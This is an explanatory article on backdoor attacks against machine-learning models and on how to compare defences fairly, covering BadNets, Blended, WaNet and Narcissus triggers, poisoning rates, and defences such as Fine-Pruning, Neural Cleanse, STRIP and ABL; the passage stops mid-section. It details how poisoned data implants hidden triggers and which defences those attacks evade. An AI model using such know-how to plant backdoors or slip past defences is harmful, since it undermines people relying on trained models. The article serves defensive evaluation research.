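# Comparing backdoor defences fairly across many kinds of attack

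## Backdoor attacks, defences and the basic measures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or feature chosen by an attacker. On other inputs the model works as its owner expects. The usual example is the road-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. The classifier made this mistake on about 90% of the stickered stop signs in the test data. When the researchers stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, it made the same mistake with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the backdoor.

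A gap that small gives a buyer no reason to be suspicious. People test models on ordinary data, which contains no triggers. Researchers have proposed a great many defences since. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025. They concluded that the papers' set-ups, measures and assumptions differ so much that comparing the defences fairly is nearly impossible.

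### Implanting a backdoor

An attacker often needs only to tamper with a little of the training data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested one of the simplest cases, using 8,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They randomly picked 400 images of digits other than zero (5% of the training set), painted a 3×3 white square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed its label to 0. Then they trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on all 8,000 images in the ordinary way.

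The forest scored 94.80% on 2,000 clean test images, one more correct image than the same kind of forest trained on untouched data (94.75%). Khan and Abusaqer then stamped the white square on the test digits that were not zeros, and the forest classified all of them as zeros. Clean accuracy (CA) is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, here 94.80%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, here 100%.

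The standard explanation for why a model picks up the square so readily, given in *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), is that nothing else in a relabelled 7 points towards zero, so the trigger is the easiest thing for the model to use. MNIST makes this unusually easy because the bottom-right corner of a clean digit is always dark, as Gu and colleagues checked for their own version of the attack. By contrast, when Khan and Abusaqer gave 5% of the images random wrong labels and no trigger, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.05% to 87.65%, compared with 90.10% with the backdoor.

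In the notation of Abad and colleagues, lightly tidied, the clean training set is

$$D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N},$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct label. The attacker picks $M$ of these examples and applies a function $\varphi$ that inserts the trigger $t$, which gives $\hat{x}=\varphi(x,t)$. The attacker then replaces the label with the target class $\hat{y}$. The model trains on the $M$ altered pairs $(\hat{x},\hat{y})$ together with the examples that the attacker left alone. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered,

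$$\epsilon=\frac{M}{N},$$

so in the MNIST case $N=8{,}000$, $M=400$ and $\epsilon=0.05$.

The nominal poisoning rate can differ from the poisoned share of the training set. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set and kept the originals, so a nominal rate of 10% turns 60,000 images into 66,000, of which 9.1% are poisoned.

### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a kind of trigger, a labelling strategy and a way of implanting the backdoor. Four distinctions separate most of the families.

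Triggers can be local or global. The BadNets sticker is local: it covers a small patch and leaves the rest of the picture alone. The Blended attack, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a second image $k$ into the whole of the first:

$$\hat{x}=\alpha k+(1-\alpha)x.$$

A blended attack mixes a pattern, such as a Hello Kitty image, into the whole photograph. With a blend ratio $\alpha$ of 0.2, each pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths original photograph. Against a face-recognition system with about 600,000 images in its dataset, 115 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%. A defence that searches for a small suspicious patch would find little evidence of this attack, because the pattern covers the whole image.

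A trigger can also be fixed or input-specific. BadNets and Blended use the same pattern every time. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker draws random shifts for a coarse grid of points, smooths them into a warping field for the whole image, and applies that one field to every picture. The effect on pixel values varies with the picture, because a small shift changes a lot along the edge of a sign and almost nothing in a patch of sky. Subtracting the clean image from the warped one therefore gives a different residue each time. When 40 people tried to tell warped traffic signs from genuine ones, they erred on 28% of the images, against at most 7.7% for the older triggers in the same test.

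The third distinction is whether the attack changes the labels of the poisoned examples. BadNets does, which makes it a dirty-label attack, and a person who looked through the data would see sevens marked as zeros. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. The simplest clean-label attack puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This works badly because a picture of a bird already contains plenty of evidence that it is a bird, so the model can learn the class without relying on the trigger. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, all small colour photographs, in ten classes. With 25 poisoned images, BadNets reached an ASR of 88.12% when it changed the labels and 2.60% when it did not.

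Their own attack, Narcissus, avoids the problem by computing the trigger. The attacker trains a stand-in model on other, loosely related images, fine-tunes it on examples of the target class, and then searches for a faint noise pattern that raises the model's confidence in that class on all the examples at once. Adding the pattern to 25 bird pictures, with their labels unchanged, gave an ASR of 97.36%. More recently, *Checkerboard* (2026) computed its trigger from a formula, without using any data to design it. With 20 poisoned images, it averaged an ASR of 93.04% over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, at a clean accuracy of 94.43%.

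Poisoning rates are hard to compare between dirty-label and clean-label attacks, because clean-label attacks poison only images of the target class. Twenty-five images are 0.05% of CIFAR-10 but 0.5% of its bird class. Abad and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a clean-label attacker who poisons every image of the target class has still altered only 1% of the data. That attack therefore cannot be tested at a poisoning rate of 5% of the whole dataset.

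Finally, attackers differ in what they control. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few examples to the training data but knows nothing about the model. Nguyen and Tran assume one who runs the entire training process and hands over the finished network. Their attack trains the network on three kinds of image: clean images, images with the chosen warp and the target label, and images with other random warps and their correct labels. The random warps keep the network from reacting to warping in general. Some attacks require this control over training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes one, the Wasserstein backdoor, in which a second model generates the triggers and is trained to keep the victim model's internal representations of triggered inputs close to those of natural inputs.

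| Attack | Area of the trigger | Pattern | Labels | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | fixed | changed | training data |
| Blended | whole image | fixed | changed | training data |
| WaNet | whole image | varies with the input | changed | whole training process |
| Narcissus | whole image | fixed | left correct | training data |

Papers disagree on how to classify some of the attacks in this table. Gu and colleagues originally gave the BadNets attacker full control of training, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings. Later work mostly treats BadNets as plain data poisoning, including *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences. *BackdoorBench* lists WaNet as both "sample-specific" and "static", but Abad and colleagues define the two words as opposites. Abad and colleagues list Narcissus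 as sample-specific, although Zeng and colleagues compute one noise pattern for the whole target class. A claim that a defence handles input-specific triggers may therefore depend on which paper's classification it uses.

### Where a defence can act

Wu and colleagues distinguish four stages of defence. Before training, the defender tries to remove poisoned examples from the dataset. During training, the defender runs the training procedure and changes it so that the model does not learn the backdoor. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for instance, spots poisoned examples by their training loss (the size of the model's error on each example).

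After training, the defender has a finished model and usually a small set of clean images. Fine-Pruning feeds the clean images through the network and removes neurons that stay dormant, on the theory that these probably contain the backdoor. Neural Cleanse computes, for each class, the smallest patch that would push any image into that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, a backdoor is the likely reason. The defender can also screen each input while the model is in use. STRIP overlays the input with clean images from various classes and flags it if the prediction stays the same, as expected when a trigger determines the prediction.

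Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed work after training, a third work during it, and fewer than 5% work before it. They use only these three stages, so they count screening while the model is in use as a post-training defence. The boundaries between these stages are also unclear. Spectral Signatures filters a dataset, but it finds the poisoned examples by the statistical trace they leave inside a model trained on that dataset. Abad and colleagues classify it as a defence during training, while Wu and colleagues place it after training.

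Defences can also be divided into detection and removal, a division that does not follow these stages. Detection means deciding whether a training example, a model or an incoming input is compromised. Removal means changing a model so that its backdoor stops working. Neural Cleanse can do both. Fine-Pruning only does removal, and it does not check for a backdoor first, so it alters clean models too.

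A detector's rates of missed poisoned examples and false alarms are not ASRs. An ASR can be measured only after someone acts on the detector's verdict, for example by deleting the flagged images and training a model on the rest. A detector can catch almost all the poisoned images and still leave enough for a high ASR. If an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets, which is 2,500 images, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 25, and 25 relabelled images were enough for the 88% ASR that Zeng and colleagues measured.

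### Computing ASR and clean accuracy

For example, a tester has 1,000 digits, 100 of each kind, and a backdoored model whose target class is 0. The model classifies 940 of the untouched digits correctly, so its CA is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 digits that are not zeros. The model classifies 855 of them as zeros, so its ASR is 855/900, or 95%. After a defence is applied, the repaired model classifies 925 clean digits correctly and 36 of the 900 triggered digits as zeros, so its CA falls to 92.5% and its ASR to 4%.

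Leaving out the real zeros matters because a perfectly repaired model still classifies them as zeros, with or without a white square in the corner. Counting those 100 images would have given the perfect repair an ASR of 10%. Khan and Abusaqer and Zeng and colleagues all exclude such images. Even then, the lowest ASR to expect is slightly above zero, because an ordinary model makes mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found an ASR of 0.44% for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model.

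Other choices also affect the ASR. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target class a probability above 0.85. Zeng and colleagues amplified the Narcissus trigger threefold at test time, reasoning that people inspect incoming inputs less closely than training data. Testing the same model with a faint trigger and a strong one measures different things.

Neither number means much alone. A "repaired" model that answers 7 to everything has an ASR of 0% and a CA of 10%. Yet in Abad and colleagues' survey about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, while only 48% and 39% reported CA. (Some benchmarks fold the two into one score, which brings difficulties of its own.)

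### Two defences with the same ASR

Two hypothetical companies each defend a model against a backdoor and measure an ASR of 4%. The first has collected 50,000 images from the public, and an attacker has put a BadNets patch on 2,500 of them. The company filters the collection, deletes the flagged images and trains a model on the rest. The second company has downloaded a finished model with a WaNet backdoor and uses 2,500 clean images of its own to repair the network.

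In a table of results the two defences would look tied, but their 4% figures measure different things. The filter's figure comes from a model trained after the filter ran, and shows whether the poisoned images that slipped through were enough to implant a backdoor. The repair's figure shows whether a backdoor already inside a network survived. The attacks also differ, as do the materials each company has. The first company could try the repair on its new model, but it would need images that it knows to be clean, and it has only the suspect ones. The second company cannot run the filter because it never received the training set. Nguyen and Tran leave training-set defences out of their main tests of WaNet for this reason.

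## What each defence assumes, and which defences can be compared

Defences differ in which materials the defender must hold, what the defender must be able to change, and what the defence assumes about the attack. The assumption about the attack is easy to miss, because a defence usually still runs to the end and produces a model when that assumption is wrong.

### What the defender holds and may change

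A defender may have the weights of a trained model, the suspect training set, some images known to be clean, or spare models for comparison. Abad and colleagues found that defences commonly require spare models, which take a lot of computation to obtain because the defender often has to train them from scratch.

Clean images are hard to get for a defender who has only the suspect data. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews 12 earlier methods for separating suspicious training examples from the rest. Every one of them needs either clean data or a threshold that the defender sets by hand, and STRIP needs both. The threshold also counts as a resource, because choosing it well often depends on knowing roughly how much of the data the attacker has poisoned.

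What a defender can change depends mostly on what they have access to. A customer who uses a model through a web service can do little except refuse inputs. A defender who has the weights can delete neurons or retrain the network, and one who has the training set can drop examples or change the training procedure. Abad and colleagues call full access white-box, query-only access black-box, and everything in between grey-box. Grey-box covers so many combinations that two grey-box defences may share no resources.

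### Defences that start from a finished model

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) assumes that a customer pays an untrusted company to train a network and keeps back some clean images. The customer runs these images through the network, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls too far. The customer then briefly retrains the network on the clean images. The method depends on the backdoor neurons staying dormant when there is no trigger. They did so in a face-recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and fine-pruning cut the ASR from 100% to 0% while clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%.

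Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to break this assumption. The attacker deletes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. The attack works against a defender who only prunes. On the face network, clean accuracy had dropped below 23% by the time pruning lowered the ASR. When the defender also retrained the network, the ASR again fell to 0%, because clean images now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, and so retraining changes their weights.

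Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) chooses neurons by their sensitivity. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, altered the weights of several networks slightly, in whichever direction did most harm. The backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one, and mostly predicted the attacker's target class, although the images contained no trigger. ANP therefore looks for a mask $m$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, that solves

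$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi|\le r}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights and biases, $L$ is its average loss on the clean images, and $r$ limits the size of the alterations $\delta$ and $\xi$. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second keeps it stable under these alterations. The defender then deletes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold. With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the ASRs of six attacks to between 0.28% and 3.98% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.47 points. With the same images, fine-pruning left the Blended attack's ASR at 65.39%.

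Neural Cleanse assumes more about the attack, namely that there is one target class and that a small pattern sends every image to it. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies any face as Bill Gates when a particular symbol is in the picture. The method searches for a class that needs an unusually small patch, which makes sense only under those conditions. If the trigger turns sevens into eights and eights into nines, no single patch pushes every image into one class, so no class stands out. If the trigger covers the whole image, the smallest pattern that imitates it may be as large as the patches for uninfected classes. Removing the backdoor depends on the same search, because the defender pastes the recovered trigger onto clean images, gives them their correct labels and retrains the model.

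### Defences that start from the training set

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume that the defender trains the model on data from an outside source. The defender first trains a network on everything, poison included. For each class, the defender takes the network's internal representation $R(x_i)$ of each example, subtracts the class average $\hat R$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each example then gets the outlier score

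$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender deletes the highest scores in every class and trains a new network on the rest.

The number of examples to delete depends on an upper bound $B$ on the number of poisoned examples, which the defender has to supply. Spectral Signatures deletes $1.5B$ examples from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 500 means deleting 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean if the bound is correct. If the attacker has poisoned 2,500 images, at least 1,750 of those survive, and Zeng and colleagues needed only 25 for a successful attack. Raising the bound to 2,500 would cover them, but the defender would then delete 3,750 of the about 5,000 images in each class.

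The method also needs the poisoned examples to lie far enough from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups reliably if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{p},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance within each group, and $p$ is the poisoned share of the class. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, but it shows how the difficulty grows: when $p$ drops from 10% to 1%, the distance it demands roughly triples. In one of their tests, with planes labelled as birds, the method missed 7 of 500 poisoned images, and 57 when there were only 250. Even so, the ASR after retraining was 2.0% in the second case, close to the 1.2% of a network trained on clean data.

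Clean-label attacks can remove the separation between poisoned and clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave Spectral Signatures the identity of the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, the defence flagged none of the poisoned images.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) observed in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that a network learns the link between trigger and target class within a few epochs (passes through the data), while clean examples take longer. Their defence, ABL, relies on this difference. It assumes that the defender controls training but has no clean data and does not know the poisoning rate. For the first 20 epochs, ABL raises the loss of any example whose loss falls below 0.5. Clean examples stay around that value, but the network learns poisoned ones so fast that their loss still drops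 below it. ABL sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and continues training on the full dataset. In the last 20 epochs, it raises the loss on the set-aside examples so that the network unlearns the trigger. This last step also assumes a single target class, so that a small sample of poisoned examples can represent all of them.

Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, ABL reduced the average ASR from 97.73% to 7.69%. But its assumption that a network learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones does not always hold. When Wu and colleagues ran ABL against a clean-label attack at 10%, all 500 examples it set aside were poisoned. At 5%, none were, so ABL's final stage unlearned clean images. They also found cases in which a network learned BadNets examples more slowly than clean ones. They suspect that data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the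 training images) is the cause, because it can disrupt a small patch. Li and colleagues switched augmentation off while ABL was isolating examples, so a tester who leaves it on is testing a slightly different defence.

### Filters for incoming inputs

STRIP, which overlays an input with clean images, presumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture and always leads to the same class. SCALE-UP needs no clean images. It multiplies the input's pixel values by each number $n$ in a set $S$, such as 2 to 12, and measures how often the prediction $F$ stays the same:

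$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x)=F(n\cdot x)\big].$$

A high score suggests a trigger. Pal and colleagues examined the cases where this inference fails. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a large multiplier can make a trigger vanish into white. Dark objects keep their shape, so a clean picture of one may score as high as a poisoned picture. For the Blended attack, clean and poisoned images had indistinguishable scores.

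| Defence | The defender holds | The defender changes | Presumed about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | model, clean images | neurons and weights | backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images |
| ANP | model, a few clean images | neurons | backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive |
| Neural Cleanse | model, clean images | weights, if removing | one target class, small trigger |
| Spectral Signatures | suspect training set | training set | poisoned examples stand apart; their number has a known bound |
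| ABL | suspect training set | training procedure | the network learns poisoned examples faster; one target class |
| STRIP | model, clean images | nothing; it rejects inputs | the trigger overrides the image; one target class |
| SCALE-UP | model | nothing; it rejects inputs | the trigger survives brightening |

### Nine attacks on five defences

*On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) tests defences against attacks that break such assumptions. The defender has downloaded a model and has a small set of clean images. Veldanda and Garg trained nine backdoored models on digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces, and ran fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP on all nine. The results below are in per cent. An asterisk means that they gave the defence the target class, a form of what they call "oracular knowledge". Where there are three triggers, the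 figures are for lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses, in that order.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, Neural Cleanse | Triggered inputs accepted by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that turns each digit into the next | 95.91 | 57.35 | fails | 99.22 |
| Fixed noise, clean-label | 100 | 14.68 | 4.77* | 43.45 |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | 99.9 | 99.62 | 99.82* | 22.22 |
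| Post-it note | 99.82 | 99.69 | 12.39 | 100 |
| Photo filter | 90.06 | 45.5 | 28.99 | 99.95 |
| Sunglasses | 99.98 | 95.97 | 38.09* | 10.34 |
| Lipstick | 91.51 | 90.53 | 28.44* | 18.42 |
| Any of three, one target | 92.22 / 92.24 / 100 | 45.04 / 64.71 / 94.94 | 0 / 0 / 8.67* | 11.79 / 63.73 / 5.84 |
| Any of three, three targets | 91.51 / 91.39 / 100 | 52.36 / 82.34 / 0 | 30.79 / 0 / 95.68* | 15.90 / 53.64 / 15.58 |

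Veldanda and Garg count any figure below 20% as a success, a threshold they consider generous. By that standard, fine-pruning succeeds only on the clean-label noise. STRIP, set to reject 3% of clean inputs, succeeds on sunglasses and lipstick. Neural Cleanse succeeds on the clean-label noise, the Post-it note and the three triggers with one target, but in two of those cases it was given the target class. Neural Cleanse is supposed to find that class itself before making the repair, so its six figures marked with an asterisk measure only the repair. A real defender could do no better than those figures and might do much worse.

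Two other defences produced few results. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) searches for a single neuron that can switch every input to the target class. It was available only as a program for CIFAR-10 and one network architecture, so Veldanda and Garg could try it on only one attack, the triangle and square, and it failed. The other defence, by Qiao and colleagues, models a distribution of possible triggers and requires the trigger's size and location as input. Five of the attacks had no sensible values to enter, because the trigger moved, came in two pieces or was one of several. The defence ran out of time on the digits and did not identify the target class for the other three attacks. With oracle knowledge, it could run on the sunglasses model, whose clean accuracy fell from 97.89% to 77.64%.

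Veldanda and Garg conclude that none of the defences works against a range of attacks, and the table supports this. The table is weaker evidence that the defences fail at what their designers claimed. Veldanda and Garg note that the Post-it note attack, which has a single target class, fits the assumptions of Neural Cleanse, and Neural Cleanse succeeded against it without help. The lipstick attack also has one trigger and one target class, yet Neural Cleanse left the attack's ASR at 28.44%, even after Veldanda and Garg had supplied the class. Several of the other attacks violate Neural Cleanse's assumptions, so its three successes in nine are a poor guide to how well it works on the attacks it was built for.

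### Failing, failing out of scope, and not applying

An attack is in scope for a defence if it satisfies the defence's stated assumptions. Failure on an in-scope attack counts directly against the defence. The Post-it note attack is in scope for STRIP because it has a single target class, as STRIP requires, and STRIP failed by accepting every triggered sign.

Fine-pruning's result on the sunglasses trigger is a harder case. Garg co-wrote both the earlier paper, which reported an ASR of 0% for fine-pruning against a sunglasses trigger in face recognition, and the later one, which reported 95.97%. Veldanda and Garg had trained their network with different settings, such as the learning rate, and clean images now activated the backdoor neurons too. It seems better to judge scope by conditions that a tester can check before the test, such as who controls training, whether the labels are correct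 and how large the trigger is. If this result were out of scope because the neurons were not dormant, no defence could ever fail in scope, since a mechanism that fails has always met a case it does not cover. Liu and colleagues gave their attacker full control of training, so a different learning rate is in scope and the failure counts against fine-pruning.

When Neural Cleanse leaves the triangle and square at 99.82%, it fails on an attack outside its scope, which does not contradict its designers' claims. The failure still matters to anyone who relies on the defence, because an attacker does not have to use a small patch. Testers should run such cases where they can instead of assuming the outcome. The attack with three triggers also falls outside the usual description of Neural Cleanse, but the defence dealt with all three once it had the target class.

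A defence is inapplicable when it cannot run, so there is no ASR to report. For example, Abad and colleagues could not apply the detector Unicorn to MNIST because it does not accept greyscale images without modification. For some attacks, Veldanda and Garg had no input to give the method of Qiao and colleagues. They label these cases "out of scope", but "not applicable" would be better. Sometimes the obstacle is the software more than the method itself. Wu and colleagues say that ANP needs a network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals between the other layers. But Wu and Wang first present the method for a network without these layers and treat batch normalisation as a special case.

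A time-out differs from other kinds of missing result because a faster computer might produce a value. Three of the defences that Abad and colleagues tested did not always finish within ten hours, and a missing value in their charts can mean a time-out or some other failure. A table of results should give the reason for each blank, partly because blanks distort averages.

### Three ways of comparing defences

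One response is to give every defence the same resources. Wu and colleagues do this as far as they can in BackdoorBench. They use the same attacks, datasets and networks throughout, and give the defences that fine-tune a model on clean data 5% of the training set to do so. Differences in the amount of clean data therefore cannot explain differences in the results. They could easily do so when each paper chooses its own amount. For example, Wu and Wang used 1% for ANP, while Li and colleagues used 5% for one of the repairs they compared with ABL.

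Any fixed number of clean images favours some defences over others, though. A method whose main advantage is that it works with 500 images gains little from that advantage in a test that provides 2,500. Defences also differ in the kinds of input they take. By BackdoorBench's classification, Spectral Signatures takes only a poisoned dataset, while ANP takes a model and some clean images. Both count as post-training defences, but they have no input in common, so it is hard to say what giving them the same resources would mean.

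Ranking defences only within groups that have equal access avoids this. Abad and colleagues similarly recommend comparing a new defence with others that have similar threat models or objectives. Such groups also match the choice a defender faces, since a company with a downloaded model has no use for a dataset filter. But the groups quickly become too small to rank. Abad and colleagues sort 16 defences by training stage, by what the defence inspects and by whether it works while the model is running. This produces 15 groups, all but one of which contain a single defence. They chose the defences for variety, so other selections would be less scattered. Grouping also hides a comparison that some people need, because a company that could either collect data or buy a finished model may want to know which choice is easier to defend.

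The third approach is to test each defence under its own assumptions and report those assumptions alongside the results. Abad and colleagues do this in their experiments, saying that they "do not follow a specific threat model". No defence is excluded for lack of a competitor, and none receives resources its designers did not ask for. The weakness is that readers will still compare the numbers. If a chart lists a method that controls the whole training process next to one that only sees predictions, readers are likely to rank them, whatever the text says about assumptions. The approach is also not entirely neutral, because Abad and colleagues assume throughout that the defender has a clean holdout set, which Pal and colleagues consider unrealistic for a buyer of untrusted data.

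Of the three approaches, only ranking within groups produces an order a defender could act on, provided that defences are grouped solely by the resources they need and not by how they work. Within a group, it makes sense to give each defence the same amount of clean data. The full table, with assumptions but no ranks, can be included alongside the rankings for readers still choosing between groups.

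### Moving a defence into another group

The groups can be larger than they look, because a defender can turn some resources into others. A defender with a training set can train a model on it in the ordinary way and then inspect or repair that model. Spectral Signatures works like this, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes its newer use on models of source code. A defender can just as easily apply a filter for incoming inputs to a training set, by training a model and running the filter over the training examples. BackdoorBench lists STRIP twice for this reason, once as an inference filter and once as a dataset filter.

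Li and colleagues used this conversion when they compared ABL with fine-pruning. They trained backdoored networks on the poisoned data and then applied fine-pruning to them, which left an average ASR of 75.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.69% for ABL. Converting in this direction is sound. Fine-pruning had the advantage of clean images, which ABL's defender does not have, but it still performed worse.

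The owner of a suspect dataset may be able to find clean images inside it. Meta-Sift, one of the methods that Pal and colleagues discuss, tries to pick out such a subset. They point out that this is easier than finding the poison, because in a dataset with 45,000 clean images and 5,000 poisoned ones, the method needs only some of the clean ones. The first company could therefore sift its collection, train a model and repair it with the sifted images. Any poisoned image that the sifting missed would be used in the repair, so a tester should score the whole chain as one defence and count the resources used at every step.

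A defender with only a model cannot recover the training data, and so cannot delete poisoned examples from it or watch how quickly a network learns them. Li and colleagues tested part of ABL without the training data. They used Neural Cleanse and 500 clean images to reconstruct trigger patterns from a backdoored model, then applied ABL's unlearning step to those patterns. The ASR fell from 100% to 0.12% for BadNets and to 1.17% for Blended. That is a good result, but this version omits the part of ABL that isolates poisoned examples, and it needs clean images and a trigger that Neural Cleanse can imitate. It therefore belongs in the table under its own name, as a new defence for people who have only a model.

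## Choosing the attacks for the test

In most published tests, the designers of a defence choose the attacks themselves. The survey by Abad and colleagues shows which attacks they usually choose. Fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP all looked much weaker when Veldanda and Garg chose the attacks instead.

### The attacks in 183 defence papers

A typical paper in the survey tests its defence on one to five attacks, most often BadNets and Blended, both from 2017. Abad and colleagues name SIG, a clean-label attack that lays a faint wave pattern over the whole image, as the newest of the five most common attacks. Barni, Kallas and Tondi presented SIG at a conference in 2019, in a paper that *TARE* (2026) cites. Abad and colleagues mistakenly date it to 2021, and their reference for it leads to a different paper, about finding backdoors from a network's weights. The most common attacks may therefore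 be older than the survey's dates imply.

Some old attacks are still hard to stop. When Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, most defences dealt well with BadNets, but most struggled with Blended on all four datasets. The bigger problem with a short list of old attacks is that designers know it in advance and can build a defence that handles those attacks and little else. Some recent work uses a broader set of attacks. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests a new defence on six dirty-label and four clean-label attacks, the newest from 2025.

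The datasets are also small and familiar. Abad and colleagues report that 73% of the defences rely on MNIST or CIFAR-10. In their conclusion they write that these defences were tested on nothing else, but in their introduction only that the tests included one of the two. The weaker claim is more plausible, because they also found that most papers use three datasets. About 20% of the papers use ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

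About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind. The share is roughly 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Abad and colleagues write that tests against adaptive attackers almost never happen, which does not fit their own count. Only 9 of the 183 papers report how stealthy their attacks are.

### Variety matters more than number

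Ten versions of BadNets with patches of different colours would test much the same thing ten times and distort any average over the attacks. Abad and colleagues therefore advise testers to look for attacks with different properties instead of just adding more. Whether an attack changes the training labels can alone make a large difference to how well a defence works. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), two defences for language models cut the average ASR of dirty-label attacks to below 14% but left that of clean-label attacks at 87% or more.

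Attacks also differ in where a defender could notice them. A trigger may visibly change the input. It may also give poisoned images an unusual representation inside the network, which Spectral Signatures looks for, or the backdoor may depend on a few unusual neurons or weights, which ANP tries to find. An attack can be stealthy in one of these places (the input, the features or the parameters) and obvious in another. Abad and colleagues give the example of WaNet, whose warping is hard to see although the poisoned images stand out in the features. Adap-Blend's poisoned images are hard to detect in the features, but its pattern is visible in the picture.

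Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in each place. A small trace means the attack is stealthy there.

| Attacks | Trace in the input | Trace in the features | Trace in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Blended | small to mixed | large | large |
| WaNet, BppAttack | small | mixed | mixed to large |
| Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend | mixed | small | mixed |
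| Narcissus, Grond (clean-label) | large | small to mixed | small |
| DFST, DFBA (attacker controls training or edits the model) | mixed | large | mixed to large |

They also checked whether different measures ranked the attacks in the same order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two measures of the input agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.69, and the features and the parameters agreed moderately, at 0.42. The average was −0.09 between the input and the features. It was −0.28 between the input and the parameters, so attacks with fainter triggers tended, if anything, to leave larger traces in the parameters.

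A suite needs several attacks, rather than Grond alone, to cover the input, the features and the parameters. Tajalli and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the survey, found that Grond left the smallest trace in the parameters. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in a picture, left the smallest in the input, and Adap-Patch left the smallest in the features. Abad and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in all three places, but Tajalli and colleagues found it only about average in the place where it did worst.

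The differences also matter for defences. Tajalli and colleagues compared the traces with the results of ten defences, controlling for the dataset and how well each attack worked initially. Smaller traces in the input were associated mostly with escaping defences that examine inputs, and smaller traces in the parameters with escaping those that prune or repair the network. No measure predicted the results of all ten. A suite of attacks with faint triggers would therefore be hard for defences that examine inputs, but might be quite easy for those that prune or repair the network.

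### More poisoning can make an attack easier to stop

Abad and colleagues write that the low poisoning rates in many papers bias the results in favour of the defences. They appear to assume that an attack gets harder to stop as the attacker poisons more data. Wu and colleagues tested this for BackdoorBench on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

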